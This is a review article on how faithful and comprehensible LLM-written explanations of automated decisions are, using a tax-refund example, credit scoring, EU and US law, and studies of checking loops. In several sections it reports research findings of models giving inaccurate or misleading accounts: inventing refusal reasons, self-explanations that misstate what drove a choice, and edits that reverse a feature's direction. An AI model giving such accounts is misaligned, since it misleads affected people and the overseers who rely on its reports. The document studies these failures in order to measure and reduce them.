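# Faithfulness and comprehensibility in explanations of automated decisions written by language models

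## Why do language models now explain automated decisions, and what must the explanation achieve?

An automated decision is an outcome in a person's case that a computer program reaches with little or no human judgement. Many of these programs apply fixed rules. A benefits agency's program compares a household's income with a limit and grants or refuses the claim. A hospital's access control system checks a nurse's role and ward against a policy and allows or blocks access to a patient's file. Public bodies also assign building permits and compute traffic fines this way (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025, *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*).

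Other decisions result from a series of steps in a set order, and the outcome depends on how far the case gets. For example, a tax authority checks that a tax return is complete, then assesses whether the taxpayer qualifies for a refund, then calculates the refund and pays it.

People who receive an automated decision often want to know why it was made. Some organisations now want large language models, programs that produce fluent text on request, to write the explanation. The explanation needs two qualities, and it can have either without the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reports the decision logic, meaning the rules, process steps and case facts that produced the decision. Comprehensibility is the degree to which the intended reader can understand it. The most important reader is the affected person, the one whose case the system decided.

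### A tax return with two papers missing

*Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (Limonad, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tax refund process simple enough for people in most countries to recognise. The taxpayer files a return with income statements and receipts (step 1). The authority validates it by checking for missing or invalid information (step 2). If the return passes, the authority assesses whether the taxpayer is eligible for a refund (steps 3 and 4), calculates the amount from items such as overpaid tax and deductions (step 5) and issues the money (step 6). Step 7 is a notification to the taxpayer. A return that fails validation goes straight from step 2 to step 7.

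In one case, a taxpayer's file lacks the income statements for March and June. The tax authority tells the taxpayer to correct and resubmit the return, and the taxpayer asks why.

The case stopped at validation, so nobody assessed whether the taxpayer was eligible. A letter that gave high income as the reason would be easy to read but false. Most taxpayers could do nothing with a letter reporting that validation returned a negative result and control passed to step 7, even though it would be true. A good explanation tells the taxpayer that the check found no income statements for March and June, so the authority sent the return back before looking at the refund.

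The example is tidier than most real cases, since the researchers made up the process and the facts and so know the right answer. That is also why it's useful: anyone can hold an explanation up against it. (The same team went on to ask 128 people to rate explanations of this case and two others.)

### Why a separate model does the writing

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. It can write a whole letter by repeating that prediction. The prompt is the text someone gives it to work from, usually an instruction and the material the task needs. In the tax case, the prompt contains a description of the process, the applicant's details, the decision and the taxpayer's question.

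The language model that writes the letter usually had no part in the decision, and there are good reasons to keep it that way. Guintchev and colleagues write that legal certainty requires, among other things, consistency, meaning that substantially identical cases should end the same way. A coded rule always gives the same result for the same inputs, whereas a language model's output can vary between runs, and the model can misapply a rule it has just quoted correctly.

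Coded rules, by contrast, decide reliably, but non-experts can't read them, and the program may not state its reasons explicitly. The problem is worse when a statistical model makes the decision. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual arrangement in credit scoring. A trained model predicts the risk that an applicant won't repay. A second method, SHAP, calculates how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the prediction. Its output is a set of numbers such as +0.135, which a loan applicant can't be expected to interpret. So a language model, which plays no part in the decision, receives the most influential numbers along with the applicant's details and turns them into prose. One of the resulting letters tells a refused applicant that the 48-month loan they asked for is far longer than the average of around 18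 months among approved applicants.

Organisations could do some of this before, with stock sentences for each outcome. According to Limonad and colleagues, newer models can also tailor the text to different audiences, without anyone having to train a special model just to explain. They mention Skatti, a chatbot the Swedish Tax Agency uses to help people with tax questions. Skatti shows that tax authorities are willing to put such software in front of the public, but answering general questions is easier than explaining what happened to one person's return. It is unclear how many organisations already send model-written explanations to real applicants.

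Splitting the work limits the writing model to the case information in its prompt. If the prompt leaves out June, the model can't report that June is missing, and it may fill the gap with a plausible statement about tax returns in general. But the split also lets a checker compare the explanation with the decision logic, because the two exist separately.

### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers at least decisions that a system makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on the person.

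The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, this information showed that her credit was very good.

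CK could follow the explanation she was given, but it apparently described something other than the assessment that lost her the contract. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which means the explanation must be faithful. If the Vienna court confirms that the real profiling differed from the equal-weights version, the company must explain how the real profiling reached its result.

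Article 12(1) also requires the information to be comprehensible. It must come in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", in clear and plain language. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore ruled out the most obvious way of being faithful, which is to disclose everything. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. An expert in the Vienna proceedings had wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value CK received on each factor, the intervals behind those values and a year's worth of scores for comparison. But the Court said that in a case like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The taxpayer, for example, would learn that the return would not have been sent back for missing statements if the file had included those for March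 and June.

The shorter explanation is easier to read but harder to check. The Vienna court thought that CK could verify what the company told her only if she had the expert's full list. Under the judgment, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see, so CK might have to rely on someone else to check whether her explanation is true.

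The second European text, Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, is newer and vaguer. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to decide about them. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, including those used in credit scoring, education and employment. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The word "clear" requires comprehensibility. Any requirement of faithfulness has to come from what the organisation must explain, which is the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". That wording is weaker than "actually applied", though it's hard to see how a false account of the main elements could count as meaningful.

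People probably can't use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed parts of the Act, but not Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the remaining provisions that were not postponed, which on a plain reading include Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk won't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 86 seems to have almost no practical effect, although a court might disagree. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in service before 2 December 2027.

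### What US lenders must tell applicants

The closest equivalent in the United States covers only credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to provide an adverse action notice, which must state either the reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

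The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it that sets a stricter standard of faithfulness than Article 86. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Lenders may choose among several methods of identifying the principal reasons, and these methods can give different results.

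Some of the comments are directly relevant to the tax return case. When an application is scored and then reviewed by a person, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. A lender that lacks the data to decide may refuse an application as incomplete. But if it had enough data and decided on the merits, it may not give "incomplete application" as the reason, even if some papers were missing, because the missing papers were not why it refused.

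The CFPB asks for very little on comprehensibility. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may therefore list "length of residence" when the problem was that the residence was too short. The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender could therefore comply fully and still leave the applicant confused. European judges would probably not accept such a notice under the GDPR, given what they required for CK.

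These requirements are still in force. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The comment that requires accuracy remains, although the agency withdrew two circulars on these notices in algorithmic lending on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. One of them, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), addressed whether lenders that use AI may pick a reason from the agency's sample checklist when it isn't the accurate one.

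None of these laws fits the taxpayer's case perfectly. Regulation B is about credit, a fixed validation rule may not count as a high-risk AI system, and a request to resend two papers may be too minor for the GDPR right to apply. A tax authority still has an older and more general duty, which Guintchev and colleagues call the principle of motivation. It requires a public body to give the legal grounds for its decision and explain how they apply to the facts, so that the citizen can understand and contest the decision.

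### What applicants for food assistance wanted to know

People need more than a written reason to contest a decision. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people whom the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance scheme, had rejected at least once. The researchers showed them a simulated rejection letter and let them question an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and could draw on a SNAP policy manual. The group was small, came from a Reddit forum and was well educated (nine had a bachelor's or professional degree), so people who struggle more with official letters may well want other things.

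Applicants complained that rejections came with vague reasons, so they reapplied without knowing what to fix. They also couldn't follow how the agency had calculated a benefit, so they couldn't check the amount or see that they could challenge it. One applicant wondered whether a caseworker would treat money lent by a relative as a loan or as unearned income, and wanted a standard answer.

They wanted to know which regulations applied to their own situation, why each element of the calculation counted, and how another programme such as Medicaid might affect their food benefits. They also wanted to know where the problem lay, so that they could appeal or reapply. This last request is for what the field calls recourse, a change the affected person can make that would alter the decision. The CFPB's comments don't require lenders to supply it, and the prompt for the tax case excludes it with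 an instruction to leave out any required actions.

One participant compared the letter's two sentences with the assistant's fuller answer and reported understanding all of the assistant's answer very well. But the assistant worked from a manual and had no information about how a caseworker had applied the rules to anyone in particular, so a clear answer was not evidence of what had happened in that person's case. Some participants wanted the assistant to show where in the regulations an answer came from, and some would have phoned the SNAP office to double-check. Five of the ten accepted its answers without checking.

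## What do faithfulness and comprehensibility mean when the decision logic is known?

The applicants who questioned the SNAP assistant could not check its answers against what a caseworker had done. When a rule system makes the decision, the agency can compare an explanation with the rules and the facts of the case, because it has both.

Decades ago, people built expert systems that reasoned from hand-written rules, so the decision logic was known. The builders could make an explanation faithful by paraphrasing the rules the program had applied, but users didn't find the paraphrases easy to follow.

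### How researchers define the two qualities

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, divided faithfulness into soundness and completeness, two terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation covers. Replacing the real calculation with a simpler one reduces soundness, and leaving out reasons reduces completeness.

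A study of a program that recommends music varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations separately. The program chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, which are chains of simple questions about a song's tempo, loudness and so on. Some of the 17 participants read sheets that described these trees accurately, while others read about a tree with only one question. Three of the four people who understood the program best had received the most accurate and complete explanations.

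Participants also rated soundness and completeness on 21-point scales. Their two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average, although the researchers had made some explanations much better on one quality than the other. People who read complete but oversimplified explanations rated them as slightly more sound than complete, the opposite of how the explanations were designed. With only seventeen people in four groups, the study is weak early evidence that readers may not distinguish qualities that researchers define separately.

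Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, also considered whether readers can understand an explanation. They reviewed five years of literature, in which the same word was often used for different things, and proposed that an explainable system needs both fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and interpretability, which they equate with comprehensibility. Fidelity again consists of soundness and completeness. Interpretability consists of clarity, meaning that the explanation gives a single unambiguous rationale that stays similar for similar cases, and parsimony, meaning that the explanation is compact. The six dimensions that Limonad and colleagues asked people to rate include close counterparts of all four properties.

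Clarity and parsimony in this sense are properties of a text, so a text can have both without anyone understanding it. For example, "Validation negative, proceed to step 7" is short and unambiguous, but a reader who doesn't know the procedure may not understand it. Markus and colleagues accept that an explanation's usefulness depends on the reader's expertise, so it makes little sense to call a text comprehensible without saying to whom.

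In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers not to confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. So neither readers' approval of an explanation nor their success at a task is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

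Plausibility also differs from comprehensibility. If the tax authority said in a letter that it had returned the file because of the phase of the moon, readers would understand the explanation but would not find it plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. This is a good argument about neural networks, but it fails for a rule system, where a tax official can read the validation rule, open the file and see which statements are missing. The taxpayer usually can't, so unless someone supplies the facts, the taxpayer can judge only whether the letter is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Limonad and colleagues supplied the facts by showing raters a reference explanation, the researchers' own correct account of the case.

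Their other proposal, to measure faithfulness by degrees, does apply when the decision logic is known. They make it because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it goes wrong. For example, a two-sentence letter may give the right stage of the tax process but fail to mention one of the missing papers, and calling it "unfaithful" would ignore what it got right.

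### What the explanation has to be faithful to

Researchers use "faithful" in three senses. An explanation may be faithful to the decision logic, to the material in the language model's prompt, or to the language model's own reasoning.

Faithfulness to the prompt is the easiest to check. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model reads a written explanation and extracts the value and importance rank of each feature. A checker then compares these with the table of SHAP scores that the explanation was based on. If everything matches, the checker reports that the explanation is "100% faithful to the SHAP table".

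But the table itself can be misleading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, can rank a feature that appears in no minimal reason for the outcome above a feature that appears in one. An explanation that accurately restates such a table from its prompt would still misrepresent the decision logic.

Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, want an explanation of a process outcome to reflect the steps that actually led to it. One step can come before another without causing it, so they add a list of causal links to the prompt. Software estimates these links from the recorded times of past runs, and if it gets one wrong, an accurate summary of the prompt will repeat the mistake.

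Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the language model also sometimes invents a reason for a refusal when nothing in the prompt seems to support it.

Much of the research on language models' explanations concerns the model's own reasoning. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and researchers ask whether the explanation describes how the model reached that answer. They can't check this directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

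Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process works. They also distrust the usual test, which deletes the words the explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. A language model may still classify a review as positive after researchers remove every positive word, and it may change its answer because of a comma.

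Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They asked 18 models, all now a generation or more old, for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

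(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points and scores 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predicting models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

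Neither the worry nor the optimism about self-explanations applies directly to the tax letter, because the model that writes the letter didn't make the decision. Mayne and colleagues found that models explained their own behaviour better than other models did, even stronger ones, and they attribute this to self-knowledge. The model writing the tax letter lacks that advantage, but its prompt contains a description of the decision process, and nobody can give a model an equally readable description of its own workings. Herrewijnen and colleagues treat putting another system's explanation into words as a separate use of language models, and they worry that it can lead to omissions, over-interpretation and invented causes. If an organisation let the language model decide the case as well, the research on self-explanations would apply in full.

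### Why the check can be exact

A rule system is a function *D* that takes the facts of a case *x* and returns a decision *D(x)*. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, uses this to work out which reasons are correct. A set of facts from *x* is sufficient if *D* returns the same decision for every possible case that shares those facts. The set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any fact would make it insufficient. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) applies the same idea to statistical models, under the name "abductive explanations".

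Suppose the validation rule only requires an income statement for every month. If the March statement is missing, the authority sends the return back regardless of the taxpayer's income or anything else in the file, so "March is missing" is a minimal sufficient reason. "June is missing" is another. Neither reason involves the amount of income, so a letter that gives high income as the reason is false, and we can establish that without relying on anyone's opinion.

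A program can often try every combination. The public housing rules that Arunkumar V coded involve ten facts, which together allow 2,304 different applications.

The check is exact only for the rules as coded. Real regulations contain provisions that are hard to code, and Arunkumar V records the ones left out. In the tax process, validation also includes a review of the return's accuracy, which may require judgement. Errors can also arise when someone turns the explanation's prose into a list of facts that a program can check. Arunkumar V had a language model do this and compared its lists with a person's for 200 explanations. In 95% of cases, the two lists led to the same verdict on whether acting on the explanation could change the decision.

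### Five letters about one tax return

The authority has returned the file because the income statements for March and June are missing. These four letters cover every combination of faithfulness and comprehensibility.

| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Your return did not include income statements for March and June. We sent it back before looking at whether you are due a refund." | "Activity 2 returned a negative completeness result for income documentation, periods 03 and 06. Control passed to activity 7; activities 3 to 6 did not execute." |
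| **Unfaithful** | "Your income last year was too high for a refund, so we sent your return back." | "Activity 3 returned a negative eligibility result against the applicable income parameter. Control passed to activity 7; activities 5 and 6 did not execute." |

A taxpayer who reads the faithful and clear letter learns which papers are missing and that the refund has not been refused. The faithful but unclear letter contains the same facts, and a knowledgeable reader could work out what "periods 03 and 06" means. Most taxpayers would have to ask an accountant or call the tax office, and some would miss a deadline in the meantime.

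Even an accountant could not work out the truth from the clear but unfaithful letter alone. The taxpayer may give up a refund that is due, or spend time collecting evidence about income that nobody has assessed. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of model-written explanations in credit scoring, similarly warns that a wrong narrative is worse than a wrong table because readers prefer prose to tables of numbers.

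The unfaithful and unclear letter is just as false but probably less harmful, because a taxpayer who can't follow it is more likely to call the office, where someone can check the file.

A fifth letter doesn't fit neatly into the table: "Your return did not include an income statement for March. We sent it back before looking at whether you are due a refund." The letter is true and easy to read, but it doesn't mention that the June statement is also missing. The taxpayer sends the March statement, and the authority returns the file again because it still lacks the one for June.

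This letter is fully sound, so any fault must be in its completeness, which researchers define differently. Kulesza and colleagues require an explanation to cover the whole system. Even the best letter in the table fails that standard, because it leaves out how the authority calculates refunds. Markus and colleagues require enough information to compute the output for a given input. The March letter meets that standard for this one return, because a missing March statement settles the outcome.

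*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models justify decisions under rules, comes closer to what the taxpayer needs. It counts an explanation as complete only if it covers all the required grounds, even when fewer would be enough to reach the right answer. The March letter fails that standard. Arunkumar V reports a similar letter from a public housing case, in which a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. The language model mentioned only the assets, which left the family without recourse.

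### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

The tests that researchers use to measure faithfulness also give different results for the March letter. One kind keeps the fact the letter cites and changes everything else. The letter passes this test because the authority sends back any return with March missing, whatever else the file contains. Another kind changes only the cited fact. The letter fails this test because adding March would still leave June missing, and the authority would send the return back anyway. Both results are exact, but the evaluator can't tell from the rules which test to use.

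Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, try to explain disagreements like this one. They study explanations that pick out a prediction model's important features or give each feature a score, and they rewrite eight published tests in a common form. Every test requires the evaluator to decide what the explanation means. Naming a feature could mean that the outcome depends on it, that it is enough to produce the outcome, or that changing it would change the model's score by a certain amount. The evaluator must also decide which altered cases to compare with the real one, and how to combine the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

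In one constructed example, a different explanation does best on each of three tests. A model uses four features to give a case a score of 20. Each explanation assigns an importance value to every feature, and two of the tests use only the two features that the explanation ranks highest.

| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity: average squared error in predicting the effect of removing each feature (lower is better) | Sufficiency: score lost when only the two features remain (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: score lost when the two features are removed (higher is better) |
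|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest predicts the effect of removing each single feature perfectly, yet it comes last on both of the other tests. (Comprehensiveness has nothing to do with comprehensibility, despite the name.)

Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these tests is the correct one in general. They say that all the tests check whether the model behaves as the explanation implies, and that the choice among them should depend on the explanation's purpose. The tests have this standard in common partly because Shanklin and colleagues considered only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs and left out tests that retrain the model. Still, they make the practical recommendation that evaluators say which test they chose and why it suits the use.

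They test this on the adverse action notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

The reference profile is the easier choice to justify. A notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. Similarly, one of the example methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published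 illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

Factors that work together are much harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, so the two joint factors get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

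Shanklin and colleagues point out a problem with the obvious remedy, which is to rank each factor by how much the score would fall if that factor alone changed. The ranking fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because removing one leaves the penalty in place. The tax return is such a case. Adding only the March statement or only the June statement changes nothing, so this ranking would give both missing statements an importance of zero. The bank's method would give each of them half the responsibility and put both in the letter.

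## How is a language model prompted to explain a decision?

A method that identifies both missing statements as causes of the decision helps the taxpayer only if the prompt includes both. Prompt designers therefore determine which parts of the decision logic can appear in the letter. They also set the letter's length, its style and the topics it must avoid, and these instructions can conflict with the facts they have supplied.

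### Why parking fines take so long

An organisation may have no accurate written description of a process, but its computers usually keep an event log, which records each step of every case and its time. IBM's *SAX4BPM*, an open-source software library, turns such a log into material for a prompt. Its developers, Fahland and colleagues, demonstrate it on simulated data about parking fines. When a driver parks illegally in a hazardous place, such as on a pavement or a crossing, the authority submits an extended fine and calls a tow truck. A user wants to know why these fines take so long to process.

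The library first runs an algorithm that counts how often each step in the log comes directly after another. The result, which the researchers call the process view, is a list of pairs of steps with their frequencies. One pair is "submit extended fine" and "call a tow truck".

The causal view is the list of causal links mentioned earlier, estimated with a statistical method called LiNGAM. In this view, step A causes step B if changing when A happens also changes when B happens. In the log, the tow truck always arrives after the authority has submitted the fine, but the causal view contains no link between these steps. Without the causal view, a language model could easily conclude that submitting the fine late delays the truck.

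For the feature-importance view, the library trains a prediction model on past cases and scores the details of those cases with a method such as SHAP. In the example, filling out the hazardous circumstances scores 0.9, the choice of towing company 0.6, the driver's credits 0.2 and the region of the city 0.1. The library lists each score under the step it belongs to.

All three views then go into one prompt, each under its own heading. The user's question follows, with a request for the "briefest and most concise explanation" that considers all three. In the demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the answer.

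The views serve faithfulness, and the request for brevity serves comprehensibility. These goals conflict when the answer is too short to hold everything in the views, because the prompt doesn't specify what to keep. It also doesn't specify what to do if the views contradict each other, as they seem to here. According to the scores, the paperwork is the main source of delay. But if the truck always arrives later and doesn't wait for the paperwork, slow paperwork can't prolong a case that ends when the truck arrives. The language model would have to notice the contradiction and choose which view to follow.

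Fahland and colleagues did not ask the model to be brief in their survey, to keep its output close to its default. They later proposed a limit of two or three sentences, with an instruction not to lose accuracy, because they reported that richer prompts had made the explanations seem more faithful but harder to understand. The limit might help, but it still leaves the choice of essential details to the model.

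These views also summarise many cases. They suit a manager who asks why fines are slow in general, but a driver who asks about a particular fine needs facts that the views don't contain.

### One taxpayer's question

Some of the same researchers added those facts in the tax refund study. The template that Limonad and colleagues used has these parts:

- a description of the refund process, step by step
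- a list of causal links, such as "tax return filing > validation of application", where ">" means "causes"
- a role, which is to answer individual applicants' questions about their refund decisions
- the applicant's profile
- the decision, which in the case of the missing statements is "Notify taxpayer to correct and resubmit"
- the applicant's question, "Why was I notified to correct my form and resubmit?"
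- a limit of 150 words and a ban on mentioning any required actions

The process description and the causal links are the same for every taxpayer. They help the model identify the right stage, so that it doesn't attribute a validation failure to income. But they can't explain why this return failed, because filing leads to validation for every return. The decision line doesn't mention March or June either, so the reason has to come from the applicant's profile.

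The researchers adjusted the template for a taxpayer who asks why an application isn't progressing. In this case there is no decision to explain yet, so they added a log of completed tasks, with the time of each, which lets the model report how far the application has progressed.

The template's instructions don't limit the model to the facts supplied or require plain language. Comprehensibility depends mostly on the 150-word limit and on how the model writes to applicants by default. The limit leaves plenty of room to explain two missing papers, but for a return with a dozen defects the model would have to summarise or leave some out, and the template doesn't require it to give every ground.

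The ban on required actions doesn't suit this decision well, since the decision is itself a request to act. But the ban has an advantage for faithfulness, because the process description may not cover deadlines or forms, and a model that has to give advice may make them up. The ban also makes explanations less useful to readers, though how much less depends on the case. A taxpayer who learns that the March and June statements are missing can work out what to send. In another of the study's cases, the refund is $100 short because of an old debt the applicant may not have known about, and knowing the reason doesn't tell them how to dispute the debt.

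### From feature scores to a letter

By contrast, the template that Van den Bulck and colleagues used for credit, employment and education decisions requires the model to explain what the person should do next.

Their prompt begins with a description of the data and a short explanation of SHAP values. The applicant's profile follows, with the applicant's value for every feature and, where available, the average or distribution among accepted applicants. The profile also includes the predicted probability of the bad outcome and the threshold for refusal. The prompt then lists the three features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative, in order of size. The model's task is to explain the probability, the reasons for the decision, the direction in which each of the three features pushed it, and the next step.

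The prompt then lists constraints, under which the model may not mention the SHAP numbers, algorithms or training, or use bullet points or tables. It must address the reader directly, put feature names into ordinary language and stay within 250 words.

The prompt includes the values, the ranking and the directions to keep the explanation faithful, and most of the constraints to help the reader understand it. The comparison with accepted applicants helps with both, because it adds a true fact and gives a refused applicant a way to judge "48 months".

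In the credit letter quoted earlier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the 48-month term as the main reason for refusal, followed by the low balance in the checking account. It correctly adds that the applicant's credit history counted in their favour. It then advises asking for a loan closer to 18 months, and perhaps a smaller one. The letter gets full marks on the researchers' check because every value, direction and rank matches the prompt. But the check doesn't cover the advice, and nothing in the prompt shows that the lender would have approved an 18-month loan, since SHAP values don't predict the outcome of a different application.

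Because of the word limit, a faithful statement can displace part of the explanation, and the applicants who lose out may all belong to the same group. The prompt states that the prediction model didn't use protected attributes such as race and gender, and some letters repeat this to the applicant, which is true and might be reassuring. Claude's letters to rejected law school applicants mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three when they included this disclaimer, compared with 23.6% when they didn't. Non-white applicants received the disclaimer more often than white applicants (38% against 12%). Their letters covered 14.7% of those other features on average, and 28.0% when the researchers withheld race from the prompt.

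Because the prompt bans SHAP numbers, the letter has to convey importance through the order of its sentences and words like "slightly" and "dramatically", which are easier to read than +0.135 but harder to check.

### Checking the draft before it goes out

A model can receive the right facts and still get them wrong, so some researchers now add a checking stage. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* builds the comparison with the SHAP table, described earlier, into a loop in which language models write, check and revise:

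1. The writing model receives a table of SHAP values and explains the four most important features in at most ten sentences.
2. A language model in the role of checker, which doesn't see the SHAP values, extracts the rank, direction and value that the draft gives for each feature, and ordinary code lists the mismatches with the table.
3. The writing model receives the list, its previous draft and the original prompt. It revises the draft, with an instruction not to change anything that the feedback doesn't mention.
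4. The loop ends when the comparison finds no mismatches or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

The researchers tested this on 100 predictions about credit, diabetes, strokes, students' exams and football awards. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both writer and checker, the checker found errors in 30 of the 100 first drafts, but in only 3 after two revisions.

The 90% reduction is impressive, but it looks larger because the starting drafts were poor. An older DeepSeek model wrote them in four runs, and the researchers chose the worst run to leave room for improvement.

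They also varied the feedback. In the simplest version, the feedback only identifies the error, such as a wrong value for savings. In another, code looks up the correct entry and adds an instruction for fixing the draft. A further version adds advice from another language model on how well the text flows. This table gives the number of drafts, out of 100, in which the checker still found errors after two revisions. Each model filled all the roles in its own tests.

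| Model | Error named | Correction supplied | Correction supplied, plus advice on flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama did much better with the correction. Claude and GPT-5 didn't need it, probably because they could find the right entry in the original prompt.

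Detailed corrections occasionally hindered revision. One draft about a student discussed the four features in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The checker reasonably interpreted this as ranking the feature higher. The writing model was then instructed to move the sentence, which was already in the right place, so it changed nothing.

Advice on flow damaged the explanations most. In a credit case, the adviser suggested moving the sentence about other instalment plans after all the favourable factors, because the text switched from favourable to unfavourable and back. The change would help the reader, but the factors would no longer be in order of importance. Sometimes the adviser suggested reversing the direction of a feature's effect to match common sense.

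The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the versions with an adviser kept revising drafts that were already correct, while the others stopped. A writer could also group the good news together and still state which factor mattered most. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that asking for smoother text can make an explanation less faithful. The evidence that the text became easier to follow is weaker, because the researchers only read a sample of the feedback themselves.

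The checker also makes mistakes. A draft about a football match said that one factor "slightly" improved a team's chances and that the next was a "minor" boost, which doesn't make clear which effect is larger. When the researchers allowed ten rounds instead of three, counting the starting draft, most models stopped improving after two revisions, and most of the remaining errors were the checker's mistakes. Having five models vote on what a draft claimed cut Claude's remaining errors from 3 to 1. It didn't help DeepSeek, whose errors went from 14 to 15, apparently because DeepSeek read drafts more accurately than the other four models and they outvoted it.

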